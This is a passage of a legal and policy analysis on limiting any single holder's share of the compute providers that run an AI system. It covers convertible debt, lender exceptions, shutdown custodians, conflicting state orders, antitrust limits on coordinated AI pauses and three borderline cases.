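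The European Commission ignores most options when it decides who controls a company. That is too lenient for a rule meant to protect continuity, because a holder who can take control next week can already make threats. The draft clause therefore counts any option that the holder could exercise within 90 days. This is hard on investors who never meant to exercise their options, so the body could require them only to give notice of an option unless they exercise it.

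Convertible debt is harder because the number of shares the lender would receive may depend on the share price. Suppose a provider has 70 million shares, and a lender can convert a $300 million loan into new shares at the market price. At $10 a share, the lender would get 30 million of 100 million shares, or 30%. At $5, it would get 60 million of 130 million, or 46%. If the owners of only half the other shares usually vote, the lender can outvote them once it has more than a third of all shares, which happens when the price falls below about $8.57. A week's fall in the share price could therefore give the lender control without any new agreement. The body should recalculate such holdings at least monthly, as if the lender had converted the loan.

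### Presumptions, split purchases and temporary holders

A presumption determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the body presumes control above 25% of a provider's votes, the rule should list what counts as proof to the contrary, such as another shareholder holding a majority. A promise not to vote shouldn't count if the holder can take it back. Below 25%, the body would have to prove control, but it could still demand the documents.

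Splitting a purchase into small steps achieves little under the draft clause, which adds up everything the holder has on a given day. A holder might instead split the rights by buying 24% of a provider's votes, having a subsidiary lend the provider money in return for a veto over its budget, and getting a friendly investor to promise its own votes. The clause covers all three if the body can prove the promise.

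An anti-avoidance rule should test whether the holder would have been over the limit if it had obtained the same rights in one deal on one day. Many such rules instead test whether the main purpose of an arrangement was to escape the rule, which invites a long argument about motives because a good tax lawyer can nearly always supply another purpose. The single-deal test will catch some investors who built up their stakes innocently, but at first they would only have to file a notice.

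Lenders and insolvency administrators need an exception, because the rule could otherwise deter them from rescuing a failing data centre company. EU merger law has one for banks that hold shares for resale, normally within a year, and one for insolvency administrators. A version for compute might read: *a lender or administrator that takes over a provider because of the provider's debts does not count as a holder for 12 months, provided that it keeps the provider's machines serving the AI system on the existing terms.* Without that condition, a lender could switch off the machines on the day it took over and still claim the exception.

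Investors also need to know when a purchase can no longer be undone. The body could have 12 months after discovering a purchase to order the holder to undo it, but no more than five years after the purchase itself unless the holder hid it. No time limit should apply to duties that depend on present power, such as giving notice before withdrawing machines. Otherwise the body could be too late to act, as the CMA was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained over OpenAI in 2019.

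### When the number stops serving its purpose

A percentage of compute is a proxy for the power to halt a system, and proxies go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research group LawAI, collects cases in which a legal rule relied on a term or measure that no longer matched the rule's purpose. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could theoretically perform per second. As ordinary computers improved, officials repeatedly raised the threshold, from 195 million in 1991 to 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the US kept using the measure until 2006.

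A compute rule could fail in the same way. If a body had set its limit on the assumption that serving Claude took 44% of Anthropic's compute, the limit would have been 17 points too strict a year later. A limit can also become too lax. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling their training compute would. If the compute needed to run a model also halved every nine months, a dangerous system that needs 2% of today's compute would need only 0.5% after 18 months. An authority that could reach 98% of the machines could then no longer guarantee stopping it.

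Other rules failed because a key term was too narrow or too broad. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed missiles that would come down before completing a circuit. A 2011 Nevada law defined driverless cars so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. A compute rule that defined providers as owners of "data centres" might not cover a company that ran the system on millions of home computers. A rule that covered anybody able to "interrupt" the system would include the local power company.

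The LawAI article recommends stating a rule's purpose in the rule, regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. The purpose of the acquisition clause might be *to prevent any one holder from stopping the AI system or threatening to stop it.* A tribunal could then use that purpose to choose between two readings of an unclear word. The article acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

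Fast updates can make a rule unpredictable. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned two chips to comply. A year later the government banned exports of those as well, with less than a week's warning. This closed the gap in the rule, but Nvidia lost products that had complied with it. Data centres take years to pay for themselves, so investors would demand a higher return if the limit could change that suddenly.

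The body can avoid much of this by fixing the formula, 1 − *m* + *r*, and updating only its measured inputs. It could publish new values every January and July and let the limit move by no more than five points each time. An emergency change could be larger but would lapse after 90 days unless the body confirmed it after a hearing. A holder that was under the limit when it bought its stake should have to give notice if a revision puts it over, but shouldn't have to sell for that reason alone.

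*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* proposes using limits on training compute as a filter for closer scrutiny. A limit on provider share can be used the same way. If crossing it only starts an investigation, an outdated limit wastes some time but doesn't force anyone to sell.

### What follows a trigger

The body can impose only the consequences that its powers allow:

| Consequence | Regulator | Treaty organisation | Developer's board | Contract party |
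|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Requires it by law | Gets it through member states | Asks, or relies on its contracts | Requires it from the other side |
| Hold on the transaction | Orders it, if a statute allows | Asks member states to order it | Can only refuse new contracts | Can sue if the provider promised not to change owners |
| Duty to diversify | Orders the developer to do it | Sets a standard for national laws | Does it directly | Gets the right to buy elsewhere |
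| Independent custody of shutdown authority | Appoints the custodian | Can be the custodian, if states agree | Hands over the developer's own authority | Writes the custodian into the contract |
| Divestment | Orders it, often through a court | Relies on member states | Can sell only the developer's own stakes | Can end the contract |

A hold is valuable because a finished deal is hard to undo. On 2 September 2026 a US judge refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange, even though the court had found that Google held illegal monopolies. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she instead imposed rules of conduct, with six years of monitoring. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the building materials company CRH agreed to sell two asphalt plants to get a purchase approved. The cases differ in many ways, but a buyer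 who still needs permission has a much stronger reason to make concessions.

A forced sale also needs a suitable buyer. If the holder of North and South had to sell South, East's owner would be a bad choice because it would then control 50%, while West's owner would control only 35%.

The developer can sometimes solve the problem without a sale. If the holder of North and South withdrew both, the system would be 10 points short of the compute it needs. If the developer secured those 10 points from outsiders in advance, the holder could no longer halt the system. The holder's purchase created the need, so it would be reasonable to make the holder pay part of the cost.

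Independent custody lets the holder keep its shares and profits but removes its power to order a cutoff alone. North's owner would need the signature of a custodian with no stake in any AI company before North could cut off the system. Competition authorities have imposed similar limits on shareholders. Skadden describes a settlement that lets Beretta buy shares in the gunmaker Ruger but bars it from placing directors on Ruger's board who aren't independent. Where the goal is to keep the system stoppable, the custodian instead needs the power to order a shutdown over the owner's objection. In both cases the rule should name a deputy, because otherwise no one could approve the cutoff or order the shutdown while the custodian is absent.

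### Orders and definitions that conflict

A state can override any private rule within its reach. If Anthropic had promised in 2026 to get a custodian's approval before shutting down a model, the directive of 12 June would have forced it to break either the promise or the law. A contract can excuse anyone who obeys a binding order, provided they tell the custodian at once, do no more than the order requires, and challenge it if the custodian asks. The government should still count as a single point of termination, because users lose the model even if the developer is excused.

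One state may also order a provider to stop a system while another orders it to keep the system running because hospitals rely on it. A treaty could provide that each order applies only to machines in the territory of the state that issued it, or that an order to stop always prevails. The second rule would make the system easier to stop, but it would also let any member state shut it down for everyone. A contract can't resolve the conflict because neither state is a party to it.

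Definitions and outcomes also differ between countries. Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery closed in October 2026 after the US Justice Department had declined to challenge it. Skadden reports that twelve US states sued anyway and settled for promises about conduct, while the European Commission made Paramount leave a joint venture. A holder that has bought a compute provider will probably argue that clearance in one country proves it has no dangerous power. The rule should therefore state that merger clearance is no defence, because the authority was not deciding whether the holder has that power.

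*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers. Countries could get some of these benefits without identical thresholds, because most of the work is establishing the facts. They could agree on how to measure provider shares and accept each other's findings about who holds which votes, then apply their own limits.

### Antitrust limits on joint action

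Competition law may prevent companies from adopting such rules together. If four developers agreed never to rent from a provider whose owner exceeded the limit, the provider could call the agreement a boycott. If six rival providers agreed to cut off the same AI system on one signal, they would be agreeing to restrict what they sell.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) analyses a related plan, a joint pause in AI development. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as one, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger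 the public. Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for leaving, help to prove that an agreement exists.

Shutting down one dangerous system is much narrower than pausing a whole industry, so a court might be more lenient. But a provider's lawyers would still have to consider the cost of losing, which can include triple damages.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI progress. Amodei (2026) warned that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and needed government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. Koenig (2026),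 in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was sceptical, saying that companies seeking new regulations and an exemption at the same time were asking for protection from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He offered to meet any developer with a concern and was considering whether to update the government's guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Most of the antitrust experts asked for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help.

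Guidance gives less protection than an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance governs only how the agencies use their discretion, although courts may find it persuasive. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and some already have. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action that paying subscribers filed six days after Amodei's essay. The subscribers allege that the other chief executives' public replies to the essay were part of an illegal agreement. Those replies are weak evidence of an agreement, but the case shows that little evidence is needed to attract a lawsuit.

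Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed a middle course. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes an affirmative defence, which a company has to prove in court, for developers that collaborate in good faith and only to address a covered AI security risk. The covered risks include loss of control over AI systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* adds that companies could coordinate limited delays or restrictions after notifying the Justice Department. The bill could therefore help with a joint emergency stop, but probably not with a cap on who may own data centres.

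*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating its version of that bill by early November.

Until the law changes, each company should adopt its own limit and sign its own contract with the custodian. Only the custodian should see everyone's prices and capacity. Felstead considers separate contracts with a common auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement between rivals, but not free of risk. A statute would be safer, because obeying a legal duty isn't a conspiracy. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined principles for legislation.

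### Three borderline cases

All three cases use the four invented providers and a 45% limit.

Suppose a holder controls North, which has 35% of the compute, and has an option to buy 60% of South, which has 20%. The holder can exercise the option today, but the sale can't close until a competition authority approves it, which usually takes 60 days. The draft clause counts any power that the holder could obtain within 90 days "without another person's consent". The holder's lawyer would argue that the authority is another person, so the controlled share is 35%. The body's lawyer would argue that the phrase refers only to people who can refuse for their own reasons, so the share is 55%. The purpose clause supports the body's reading, since a holder two months away from control can already make credible threats. Excluding "routine approvals" from the phrase wouldn't settle the matter, because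 the parties could then dispute which approvals are routine.

**A lender that raises the price.** A bank controls South and has lent money to East, which supplies 30% of the compute. East defaults, and the bank replaces its board. The exception for lenders keeps East out of the bank's total for 12 months if the machines keep serving the system "on the existing terms". East loses money on its contract with the developer, so the bank demands 40% more from the developer and threatens to let East go bankrupt if it refuses. Without the exception, the bank controls 50% and is over the limit. The developer would argue that the rule exists to prevent this kind of threat. The bank would reply that it has changed nothing yet, and that an insolvency administrator could have ended the contract. A court might well side with the bank until the new price takes effect. A body that dislikes this result could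 withdraw the exception as soon as a lender demands new terms, but some lenders would then refuse to rescue a provider.

**A backup can depend on the company it replaces.** The chips at all four providers need a new digital certificate every day from the same software company. In the latest rehearsal, the developer switched to a substitute in 65 hours, within the 72-hour limit. But its engineers used technical manuals licensed from that company, and without them the switch would have taken about a week. The software company's lawyer would argue that the company isn't a single point of termination, because the substitute worked in the rehearsal. The body's lawyer would argue that a company willing to withhold its certificates would also cancel the licence. The answer may depend on whether the developer could lawfully keep using its copies of the manuals after a cancellation. That is a question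 of copyright and contract law, and the answer can differ between countries.
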